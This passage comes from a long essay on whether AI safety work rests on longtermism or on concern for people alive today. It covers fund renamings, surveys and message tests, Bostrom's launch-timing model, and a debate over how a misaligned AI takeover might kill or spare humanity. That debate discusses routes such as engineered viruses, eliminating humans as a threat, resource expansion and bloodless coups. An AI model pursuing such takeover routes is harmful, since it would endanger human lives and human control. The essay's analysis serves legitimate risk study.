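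Townsend added that Giving What We Can would be happy to recommend projects in this area that make sense only to a longtermist. A donor who gives to the Risks and Resilience Fund to help people now living could therefore end up paying for a refuge that is designed to repopulate the Earth and would save very few of them. Giving What We Can explains the longtermist case on its website, but a donor who goes only by the fund's name may not learn of it.

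The sharpest reply came from a technical AI safety researcher who posts as Vanessa. In an earlier comment on Zabel's memo, she had written that preventing an AI catastrophe was her life's mission, although she was not a longtermist and perhaps not even an effective altruist. She cared far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers, and thought the main reason to do the work was that otherwise everyone was going to die. She told Barnes that the phrase "PR concerns" made it sound as if everyone doing the actual work was a longtermist and the talk of catastrophe was just for the public. She expected more people like her to join, and wanted a coalition with room for them.

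Barnes asked her whether an impartial donor who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by funding work on AI than by funding animal welfare or global health. She said yes. She added that even a donor who cares only about one group of people has a reason to give, because something that kills most of humanity will kill most of that group. Another commenter, Ian David Moss, supported her with his organisation's rough estimates, in which preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even over a ten-year horizon. He had not compared it with animal welfare. The estimates also depend on how much funding reduces the risk, which nobody in the malaria-net dispute could establish.

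Barnes's charge therefore applies to fewer people than he suggested. Offering someone a sound reason is not deceptive just because it is not your own main reason. Campaigners who want to save a river for its wildlife, for example, can talk to anglers about fishing. Recruiters deceive people when they do not believe that the reason they offer is good enough, or when they hide a motive that would change the listener's decision. A commenter on Zabel's memo had proposed much the same rule, that recruiters may appeal to people with other views as long as they are open about their own.

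### The charge that a longtermist doctrine is hiding behind the new words

A commenter called Arepo, who had also objected to Zabel's memo, replied to Barnes that the simpler pitch had been misleading from the start. Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had all warned people that they and everyone they know might die. But Arepo thought the movement took seriously only disasters that leave almost nobody alive. People who join to survive would also want protection from a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

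This is unfair to Nanda, who had said openly that he cared about disasters short of extinction. It is a better question for the funders, because grants are more reliable evidence of priorities than names are. The Emerging Challenges Fund paid for work on nuclear weapons, and in the autumn of 2026 Giving What We Can was evaluating a fund devoted to them. The Transformative AI Fund will support work on nuclear weapons and biosecurity only where AI is involved, and Coefficient Giving concentrates on AI and pandemics. But with timelines this short, someone who counted only people alive today might also put AI first, so the grants alone don't show which moral view lies behind them.

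Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, has made a related accusation from outside the movement. In a footnote to her 2023 article, she wrote that some longtermists defend the weaker doctrine in work for the public and the stronger one in scholarly papers. Her example was MacAskill, and she was right that his book defends the weaker doctrine and his paper with Greaves the stronger one. But he published both under his own name, so anyone could read the stronger version, and he had told Alexander in public that he preferred to promote the weaker claim because he was more confident of it.

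Crary was also writing in the spring of 2023, before the three name changes, so her article cannot show that "catastrophic risk" is a cover for longtermism. The organisations' later actions give that idea only limited support. Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can both printed the old name beside the new one, and Giving What We Can kept its argument from future generations public. This suggests that their values had changed less than the names, but organisations trying to hide longtermism would have removed more of the evidence. Crary herself grants that many longtermists are sincere.

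A change of name would not answer her main criticism. She rejects adding up well-being from a detached point of view because she thinks it blinds people to injustice and to the economic arrangements that cause it. An effective altruist who multiplies a 5 percent risk by the eight billion people alive today is doing the same kind of calculation as a longtermist, but counting fewer people.

### Whether anyone still needs to talk about longtermism

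In 2025, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argued that most high-priority work doesn't depend on longtermism. The likely exception is work to make the far future better, rather than to make sure there is one. Even there, the writer, an effective altruist, thought people should focus on particular proposals, asking whether anyone can predict their effects and whether those effects will last. She would rather have read a collection of essays on governing outer space than another one on longtermism.

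One commenter agreed that people can do work that longtermists would consider excellent without being longtermists, but said that in practice longtermists made up most of the people trying to think clearly about how wild the future could be. The commenter often felt that safety researchers who were not longtermists would have achieved much more if they had thought concretely about strange AI scenarios. The commenter also argued that it is hard to explain how Open Philanthropy came to fund AI safety and biosecurity without mentioning longtermist writing, and that this writing had probably affected most of the influential technical researchers.

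The author accepted that longtermism had motivated many people, but she thought there was perhaps a 10 to 40 percent chance that talking about it had also driven away capable people who were less interested in philosophy, as Zabel had feared. The record does not show whether it did, because effective altruists did much of the early recruiting. The people who joined had usually read longtermist arguments, and those whom the arguments put off did not join and so cannot be counted. Even the commenter thought that more writing about longtermism would only weakly increase the number of people thinking seriously about the future.

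Another reply was that longtermism will matter more later. Governments now neglect cheap measures that would be worthwhile for their own citizens, so longtermists and everyone else can work on the same things. Once governments have paid for those measures, longtermists will have to turn to projects that few others want, such as making sure the future is large or that humans don't spread wild animal suffering to other planets. The commenter expected this to happen within a few decades. The author found that reasonable and conceded that longtermism already affects how a funder like Open Philanthropy divides its money between existential risks and lesser catastrophes.

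## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the dispute over whether AI takeover kills everyone

In May 2023, around the time that funders and recruiters were dropping the word "longtermism", the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no reason for wanting to avoid extinction, so longtermists concerned about future generations and parents worried about their own children could both sign it.

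In September 2025, two of the signatories, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which put the warning plainly to the general public. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI spent many years on the technical problem of making AI safe, but by 2024 it had put policy and communications ahead of technical research. Its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and the book makes that case to the public.

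### What the book asks its readers to care about

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. Their argument does not depend on caring about unborn people or multiplying a small probability by a huge number. They deny that they are warning about a fringe risk, and say the technology will kill all of us "with high probability" if developers continue on their present course.

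Yudkowsky used to write more about the far future. In his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, he argued that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. His series of posts on "fun theory" discussed what would make life worth living in a very advanced civilisation. His emphasis had changed before the book came out. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that literally everyone on Earth would die.

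Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the far future mostly on the book's website. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that they care about both people now living and the long-term future. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day and to share the universe with many strange kinds of mind, but they expect that if developers rush, the resulting AI will leave whole galaxies lifeless. They did not think these concerns important to the book's core argument, since most people don't want a rogue AI to kill them and their families. According to the website's *Resources for Chapter 5*, the book does discuss whether it would be a meaningful end for humanity to let something smarter replace it.

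Yudkowsky and Soares see no "fundamental tension" between the two concerns, because holding off on building superintelligence for the foreseeable future would serve both. This is persuasive for a pause of a few years, but during a fifty-year pause, most people alive today would die of other causes. Bostrom replied in 2026 that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose the book's argument and whose critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, called it the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. A reviewer for Lawfare thought the book had failed to settle how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what would happen before anyone built the first superhuman system. The argument that AI endangers people alive today also depends on what an AI would do with people after taking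 over.

### Soares's call for plain speech

Three months before the book came out, Soares urged other people to be equally blunt. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he wrote that many who understood the danger, especially in Washington, were being cowardly about it. He was criticizing what they said, not their tone. He argued that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat the belief as shameful. He saw no reason for shame in this case, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies shared the concern.

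He described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that a future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also thought that timid proposals make the danger harder to believe in. His main example was SB 1047, a California bill that he said more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He wrote that it would be "practically fishy" for people to ask for annual reports if they really believed everyone was about to die. He had advised the drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. They did not, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker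 bill might have become law. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a gift to established companies or to China, which suggested to Soares that the message about extinction had not reached them.

Soares admitted that he and the drafter of SB 1047 had both read the bill's failure as support for what they already believed. He cited the response to the book as newer evidence for bluntness. He and Yudkowsky had approached roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. The drafter found the endorsements surprising but was still unsure that bluntness would have worked in 2023.

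Endorsements are weak evidence of how most people would react. Many came through personal connections, most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Surveys and controlled tests of messages are better evidence. But Soares's advice does not depend entirely on what persuades the public. He was asking his audience to say what they believe, and not all researchers who expect an AI takeover believe it would kill everyone.

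### How people would die

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them as a side effect of using the resources they live on. It could burn plants and animals for energy and also enclose the sun to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth. Paul Christiano disagreed with much of the post and thought rapid industrial growth was more likely to wreck the climate first.

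An AI might also kill people because they could threaten it. Humans who had built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thought it would be easier for the first to get rid of them than to police them forever.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano thought AI was more likely to kill people through conflict than through indifference. AI systems at war with each other might take resources from people, or expand too fast for people to survive, because a lead of a few days could decide who won. A weaker AI might kill many people during the takeover, for instance by carrying out threats. One commenter on a later post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought this was by far the most plausible route to extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would face missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus would remove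 all of these dangers at once.

Greenblatt answered that successful coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Mass killing provokes resistance, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might do better to avoid it. Other commenters objected that coup leaders need a population to govern and foreigners to trade with, whereas an AI with its own robots would need neither. This weakens the comparison, although an AI would still depend on people until it had enough robots.

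### Why an AI might spare them

The main argument that people would survive an AI takeover is that an AI would have to give up very little to keep them alive. Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in autumn 2025, that doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Since the AI could eventually use the resources of a vast number of galaxies, he thought it would lose well under a billionth of them through the delay. Even a very slight reason to spare people could therefore be enough.

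The AI might have such a reason because it cares about people a little. Christiano pointed out that human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on many minor goals, including kindness to creatures they have no use for. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and that it would be strange to be sure they included no concern for the civilisation that made it.

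Soares had argued in the post that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Horses survived the motor car because some people enjoy having them around, but their numbers fell dramatically. In his reply to Christiano, he conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like people. But such an AI might replace humanity with an improved version, which he would still count as killing us.

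A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed the inference that an AI that cared slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, and still choose an extra galaxy over the Earth. Greenblatt agreed that some kinds of caring work this way, but he meant the kind most people have, which would stop them from killing a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. The dispute is therefore about whether training would produce that kind of concern, and nobody has evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

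The other possible reason for an AI to spare people is trade. Grace (2023) rejected the common reply that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argued that ants could do useful work for us, and that the obstacle is that we can't talk to them, whereas an AI and humans could talk to each other. Soares answered that a capable enough AI would take its trading partners apart as soon as it could make better ones out of their atoms.

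Greenblatt relied more on trade with third parties. The AI might one day meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humanity alive. It might also engage in "acausal trade", a bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will reason the same way. One objection was that these trading partners might prefer a frozen copy of humanity, or a zoo. Soares has acknowledged that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he did not think most people who ask why an AI would kill us have that sort of rescue in mind.

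### The estimates

Greenblatt's guess was that a takeover would kill about 50 percent of people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He called his notes "low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but he gave a figure for each cause:

| Cause | Deaths if AI takes over | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
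| An AI that actively wants people dead or changed beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The first row starts from an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt gave a 20 percent chance that this would not be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or racing against others. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 percent chance that slight concern would save people from the expansion. He then raised the chance of survival a little, because the AI might care a lot or might not want to expand quickly. In the 75 percent of cases without extinction, he expected about 35 percent of people to die from all causes. That adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, which gives the total of 50 percent.

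After arguing with commenters, he became somewhat more pessimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent.

Christiano had also put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent. In a comment on MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called the death of literally everyone very plausible, but not the most likely outcome. One of Greenblatt's readers was closer to the book's view, giving at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care about people even slightly, whether because of trade or its own preferences. On that view, nearly any takeover followed by rapid expansion would end in human extinction.

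Greenblatt thought that moderate disagreements about how deadly a takeover would be should not change what most people do. For someone who counts only present deaths, whether that is true depends on the other numbers. A 23-year-old safety researcher worked out his own risk in 2022. If a catastrophe had only a 50 percent chance of killing him, AI's share of his chance of an early death would fall from 41 percent to 26 percent. The same assumption raises Lifland's cost of saving a life through AI safety from $375 to $750, still far less than the $5,500 for malaria nets. On his figures, nets would be the better choice only if a takeover killed fewer than about 7 percent of people. Uncertainty about how many people a takeover would kill therefore matters much less than uncertainty about how much spending reduces the risk.

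### Whether "everyone dies" is the honest message

Soares's 2023 post led to an argument about his motives. He told Christiano that he had not tried to work out whether humanity might survive on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because the answer mattered little compared with "securing the cosmic endowment", meaning all the resources that a civilisation from Earth could reach. A commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed. The commenter suggested that if Soares cared mainly about the far future and had not closely examined the claim that everyone would die, he might have drifted into making it because it was useful for frightening people who did not share his concern. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody.

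Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that every plausible future he saw for humanity involved something he would squarely call death. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he only meant that it would be confined to the solar system. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those close to them.

Soares believes that everyone will die, so he is following his own advice when he says it. The commenter still had a point, because people deciding how much to trust a prediction would want to know that the person making it had thought little about the main objection. A researcher who shares Greenblatt's estimates and follows Soares's advice would have to warn instead that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average and might well kill everyone. Christiano wrote that the chance of billions of deaths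 was unacceptable whether it was 10, 50 or 90 percent.

### If people survive without power

Suppose an AI takes over, spends a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, and uses the rest for its own purposes. To a longtermist, this is nearly as great a loss as extinction, because future generations get a billionth of what they might have had. That judgement assumes that the AI's own civilisation has little value. Yudkowsky and Soares defend that assumption, but Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

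For someone who counts only existing people, the survivors' quality of life also matters. Greenblatt's survivors include people living in a shelter after the AI has boiled away the oceans. If 4 billion survivors each had 40 years left and their quality of life fell by a quarter, they would lose 40 billion quality-adjusted life years, the same loss as if a billion of them had died. But an AI that cared a little more might keep the survivors healthy and well fed, and many of the world's poorest people would then be better off than they are now.

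If people survived an AI takeover, the argument from present lives would have to appeal to freedom and security. The survivors could not change how the AI ruled them, and their safety would depend on the AI never losing its slight concern for them. Losing self-government is serious enough that people have fought wars over it, but governments have no standard monetary value for it as they do for preventing a death. A warning that people might lose any say in the future also differs from the book's warning that everyone would die.

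Some priorities would also change. Greenblatt noted that failed takeover attempts could kill large numbers of people, and that some measures could reduce those deaths without preventing an eventual takeover. Such measures matter a great deal to people alive today, but a longtermist would see almost no value in them. The same applies to research that made an AI care about people only enough to leave them in peace. Soares thinks this would be nearly as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. If he is wrong, such research could save most of the lives at stake even if nearly all of the future were still lost.

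## What surveys and message tests show about researchers' motives and public response

Nanda, Barnes and Soares relied heavily on people they knew when they judged what motivates researchers or persuades the public. Surveys and message tests offer broader evidence, but the questions about longtermism were in surveys of effective altruists in general, not in the surveys of safety researchers.

### Whether effective altruists and safety researchers are longtermists

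In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and, separately, about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited them through two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The effective altruists did no technical alignment work, but nearly all were heavily involved in some other cause.

About 30 percent of the effective altruists surveyed had a positive view of the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, and about 35 percent did not. Only 25 percent thought longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, while 45 percent disagreed. They overestimated other effective altruists' support, predicting that more than 40 percent would agree with each statement. They also overestimated how promising others would find work on AI and other existential risks. On a scale from 1 (very unpromising) to 5 (very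 promising), they predicted an average rating of 4.43, but the actual average was 3.84. They thought global health and animal welfare were more promising causes.

If many effective altruists doubt longtermism but assume that everyone around them believes it, recruiters have less reason to start with it. But the effective altruists' answers do not show what safety researchers think. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports how those researchers answered questions about their own field. More than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and most did not expect AGI within five years, though they thought their colleagues did. Researchers could give these answers whether they were afraid of dying or worried about future generations.

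AE Studio found that over 70 percent of both groups were very patient, which it thought made sense for longtermists. But it measured patience by offering choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Someone saving for retirement might choose to wait without caring about people born in a thousand years.

There was also some doubt about who counted as a researcher. One respondent heard of the survey through a training programme that needed money, filled it in largely for the $40 donation, and wasn't sure they were an alignment researcher. The same person noticed that about 55 percent of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75 percent of those who had not.

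### Rethink Priorities' objection

David Moss, who had told Barnes that nobody had tested the new wording, objected to AE Studio's claim that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism, and described the movement as split between two camps. Moss works at Rethink Priorities, which runs the regular survey of effective altruists. In his samples, which were much larger than AE Studio's, global poverty was only marginally ahead of AI risk, animal welfare was well behind both, and the most engaged people put AI and biosecurity first.

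Elsey and Moss (2024) reported on roughly 3,000 people who answered the *EA Survey* in late 2022. Forty-six percent agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 percent disagreed. Among highly engaged respondents, 47 percent gave their highest rating only to causes that Elsey and Moss classed as longtermist, and 13 percent only to causes they classed as near-term. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26 percent for longtermist causes and 31 percent for near-term ones.

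Cameron Berg replied for AE Studio that the difference probably came largely from the samples, because he had sought out people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Moss answered that this could not explain it, since his own sample contained more such people and those people put AI and biosecurity first. Berg also pointed out that AE Studio had asked how *promising* each cause was, whereas Rethink Priorities had asked how far the movement should prioritize it. His respondents had also predicted something close to Rethink Priorities' earlier results, so they knew which views the movement was known for but did not share them. Still, Berg said he would trust Moss's figures more for deciding where resources should go.

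Moss thought "promising" might suggest a cause that was young and undeveloped. He also thought people could favour longtermist causes themselves and still be neutral about whether the movement should shift towards them. His evidence about priorities is stronger, because his sample was about twelve times as large and his question was clearer. But even in his survey, fewer than half of respondents endorsed longtermism. The statement he used is close to strong longtermism, so some who rejected it may accept the weaker view.

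Elsey and Moss counted AI risk as a longtermist cause, which is the more important problem for judging motives. One commenter objected that many people working on AI risk expected advanced AI soon and could be doing the work for people alive today. Moss agreed that people might support the same cause for different reasons. He reported a correlation of 0.457 between agreeing with longtermism and preferring the causes classed as longtermist. Squaring that gives 0.21, so agreement with longtermism accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those preferences. Being comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects predicted them about equally well. Moss guessed that the two camps differed more in what evidence they would accept than in how much they cared about the future. The dispute over malaria nets is consistent with his guess.

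### Newer surveys

Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. AI risk had risen since 2022 to tie with global health as the top cause, and 35 percent of respondents called AI risk *the* top priority. Over the same period, agreement with the longtermist statement fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The average answer was neutral, but respondents still formed two camps.

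The fall in longtermism is tiny, and different people answered each survey. But support for work on AI clearly grew without a rise in longtermism, as one would expect if shorter timelines were persuading people on other grounds. Longtermists were still more likely than others to put AI first.

When a commenter asked why anyone would treat AI risk as a longtermist cause, Moss answered that respondents who rated AI highly wanted to give nearly twice as large a share of the movement's resources to longtermist causes. But the survey called that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so a respondent who wanted to stop AI from killing people alive today would have chosen it too. The allocations are therefore weak evidence of motives.

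The most recent evidence on the field's leaders is also indirect. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers that the organisers of a private summit collected from 59 attendees in February 2026. The median respondent gave a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is far above Nanda's 1 percent threshold, even if extinction accounts for only a small part of it, so most respondents could justify their work without longtermism.

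The organisers did not ask the 59 respondents whether they were longtermists, but did ask which problems deserved more resources. Of the 59, 43 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents also wanted more for "better futures", work on making a surviving civilisation go well. They leaned slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it. These answers suggest that survival was not their only concern, but someone could think AI takeover was the biggest danger and still want extra resources to go to more neglected problems. Commenters complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one circle of like-minded organisations.

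Smaller panels are even less useful. One commenter on *What is the alignment community thinking* noted that about five of the 14 researchers on its panel seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or digital minds.

### People who fear AI and reject longtermism

Some people do this work without being longtermists, as Nanda and Vanessa said of themselves. Sanjay (2023), in *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, asked other effective altruists how common this was. He argued that most philosophical objections to longtermism are unrelated to AI forecasts, so they should be as common among people who expect disaster from AI as among people who work on global poverty. They seemed to him much rarer among those who expect disaster.

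Nobody had figures, but two people suggested reasons for the pattern. One was that a high risk of extinction soon makes longtermism more plausible, because it gives people now living a way to affect the distant future. The other was that people who take one abstract argument seriously tend to take others seriously too. Either could explain why there are many longtermists in the field even if the work did not require longtermism.

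One reply gives a counterexample to Nanda's claim that hardly anyone accepts the danger but works on something else because they aren't concerned about future people. The writer had the technical skills for safety research, put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 1 to 5 percent, and said that this would be enough reason for a longtermist to work on AI safety. Counting mainly people and animals alive today, the writer estimated that reducing the risk by one in a million would be worth 8,000 lives, and expected to do more good in other ways.

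That expectation looks optimistic, since saving 8,000 people with malaria nets would cost about $44 million. But the writer also suspected that most technical safety work speeds up AI, wanted especially to serve the poor, and did not want to risk a career on something that might turn out useless. This person might have joined the field if given a convincing case that safety research helps, but would not have joined just because the argument left out longtermism.

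### Whether the public likes the new words

Funders and recruiters changed their names before anyone tested the wording on the public. MacAskill had told Alexander that message testing would be a better guide than reasoning about which message would spread. *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a funding proposal on Manifund, outlined a comparison of public reactions to longtermism, existential risk and specific catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities ran three such studies in 2024, partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

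In one survey, about 2,100 American adults rated terms on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third saw only the term, a third saw only a description, and a third saw both. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups, and people most often picked it as their least favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular even without a description. Most of the unfamiliar terms were more popular among people who read a description, but longtermism was not.

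In another survey, about 1,200 British adults rated movements and causes after seeing each one's name and description. The last column shows an estimate of how many people would choose AI safety over the item in that row.

| Item | Average liking, from 1 to 7 | Would prefer AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
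| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Longtermism still scored above the midpoint of 4, so the average person mildly liked it. Global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety were also the topics people most wanted to learn more about, and longtermism came last.

These results support the decision to drop the word "longtermism", but are weaker evidence against the idea. Rethink Priorities warned against drawing strong conclusions from a few short descriptions, and its description of longtermism was abstract. American respondents read that positively influencing the future, perhaps thousands of years away, is a key moral priority, whereas the description of global catastrophic risk reduction mentioned pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. Longtermism might have been rated higher if its description had included a concrete example, such as burying nuclear waste safely. Each person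 also rated several items, which encourages comparisons that people wouldn't usually make when hearing about a single cause.

The remaining study tested milder and stronger descriptions of the same causes on about 1,400 Americans. People generally preferred the milder ones, but the size of the preference varied widely between causes. A description of pandemic work that mentioned the possible destruction of humanity was about as popular as one that mentioned only strengthening health systems. Rethink Priorities suspected this was because COVID-19 was so recent. So mentioning the end of humanity does not always put people off, at least when they can picture the cause.

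Moss and colleagues also opened six prediction markets on the results before publishing them, and four of the markets were wrong. For example, traders wrongly expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction. These errors should lower trust in the confident advice people gave about messaging in 2022.

### Whether warnings of extinction make people act

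Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which warnings about AI would lead people to sign a petition, contact a representative or take other action, not just which ones they liked. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

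They used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Because people had to choose, they could not approve of everything. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. Each person saw a given message three or four times on average, alongside different messages each time.

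Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that it is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

Their method does not fully support that conclusion. It ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people who saw it on its own. It also did not measure whether people took action, such as signing a petition or contacting someone. The test compared extinction with other harms from AI, whereas Nanda, Alexander and Zabel had compared two reasons for caring about extinction. It therefore provides no evidence that talking about future generations would have done better.

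Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score. People become defensive when reminded of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that they have no direct evidence for the first or third in the case of AI. The defensiveness explanation also fits their own findings poorly. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people in focus groups on the children theme kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. People evidently respond to warnings about death when they can imagine how it would happen. If so, "you and everyone you know" may still be too vague, because it leaves out how those people would die.

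Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigning on jobs and children, and using the resulting pressure to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also protect against catastrophe. This goes further than the 2022 proposals by leaving out extinction as well as longtermism, and it is open to MacAskill's objection about promoting means instead of goals. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge the risk that parents who joined to protect their children might be satisfied with parental controls.

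### What matters for recruiting researchers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event consisted of a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered it. These results provide some evidence about how likely people think the danger is, but people can think it likely without acting on it, or like the cause without thinking the danger is likely.

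So a blunt warning can change newcomers' minds, at least for an evening. But these people had chosen to come and were already far more worried than the public. No comparison group heard a different argument, and there was no follow-up to find out whether people still believed the warning a month later or had changed their plans.

A campaign for legislation needs wide support, so the public's average reaction matters. That average matters less for recruiting researchers, because a message that puts most people off but leads one student in a thousand to change careers may recruit much better than one that appeals mildly to most people. Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people already in AI safety seem unusually able to engage with warnings about death. Their results for the general public may therefore be a poor guide to how the next few hundred researchers will respond.

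Surveys of AI researchers better represent the people recruiters want. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Malicious use came up more than three times as often. Yet 77 percent of the experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Researchers can easily agree that a risk deserves concern without putting it first. Most potential recruits from the field probably already accept catastrophe as a respectable subject but need a reason to work on it instead of the problems that worry them more.

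Only one of these surveys, a smaller one that Elsey and Moss ran at the end of 2023, asked people what had drawn them in. Most of its roughly 600 respondents, all effective altruists, said the movement's philosophical ideas had mattered more to them than the specific causes it worked on. Fifty-seven percent thought they would probably have joined even if the movement had done little about the causes they cared about most, and 32 percent thought they probably would not have. This gives some support to recruiters who teach the philosophy first, but the philosophical ideas include comparing charities as well as longtermism, and the survey would have missed people put off by philosophy.

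Recruiters could run a better test at little cost. They would advertise the same AI safety course to similar students with two different messages, one about future generations and one about people alive today, and count how many applied and how many were still working on the problem two years later.

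## Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence

Nanda, Alexander and Zabel expected the argument based on people alive today to support much the same work as longtermism. MacAskill had warned in 2022 that it could also make people want AI sooner. In February 2026 Bostrom, whose *Astronomical Waste* had supplied much of the case for putting safety first, published a paper on how soon people should want superintelligence if they consider only people alive today. On many of the assumptions he tried, they should want it within a few years, even at risks of extinction that most safety researchers would find appalling.

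Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will probably kill them fairly soon, and a successful operation would give them many more years in better health. They could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but they might die first. Similarly, everyone now living will die if nothing changes, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure ageing.

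Bostrom told readers on the forum LessWrong that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that only existing people matter, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament". He had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it out because the paper was already long.

### The break-even risk

The simplest version of the model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if the probability of failure, *x*, satisfies

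(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

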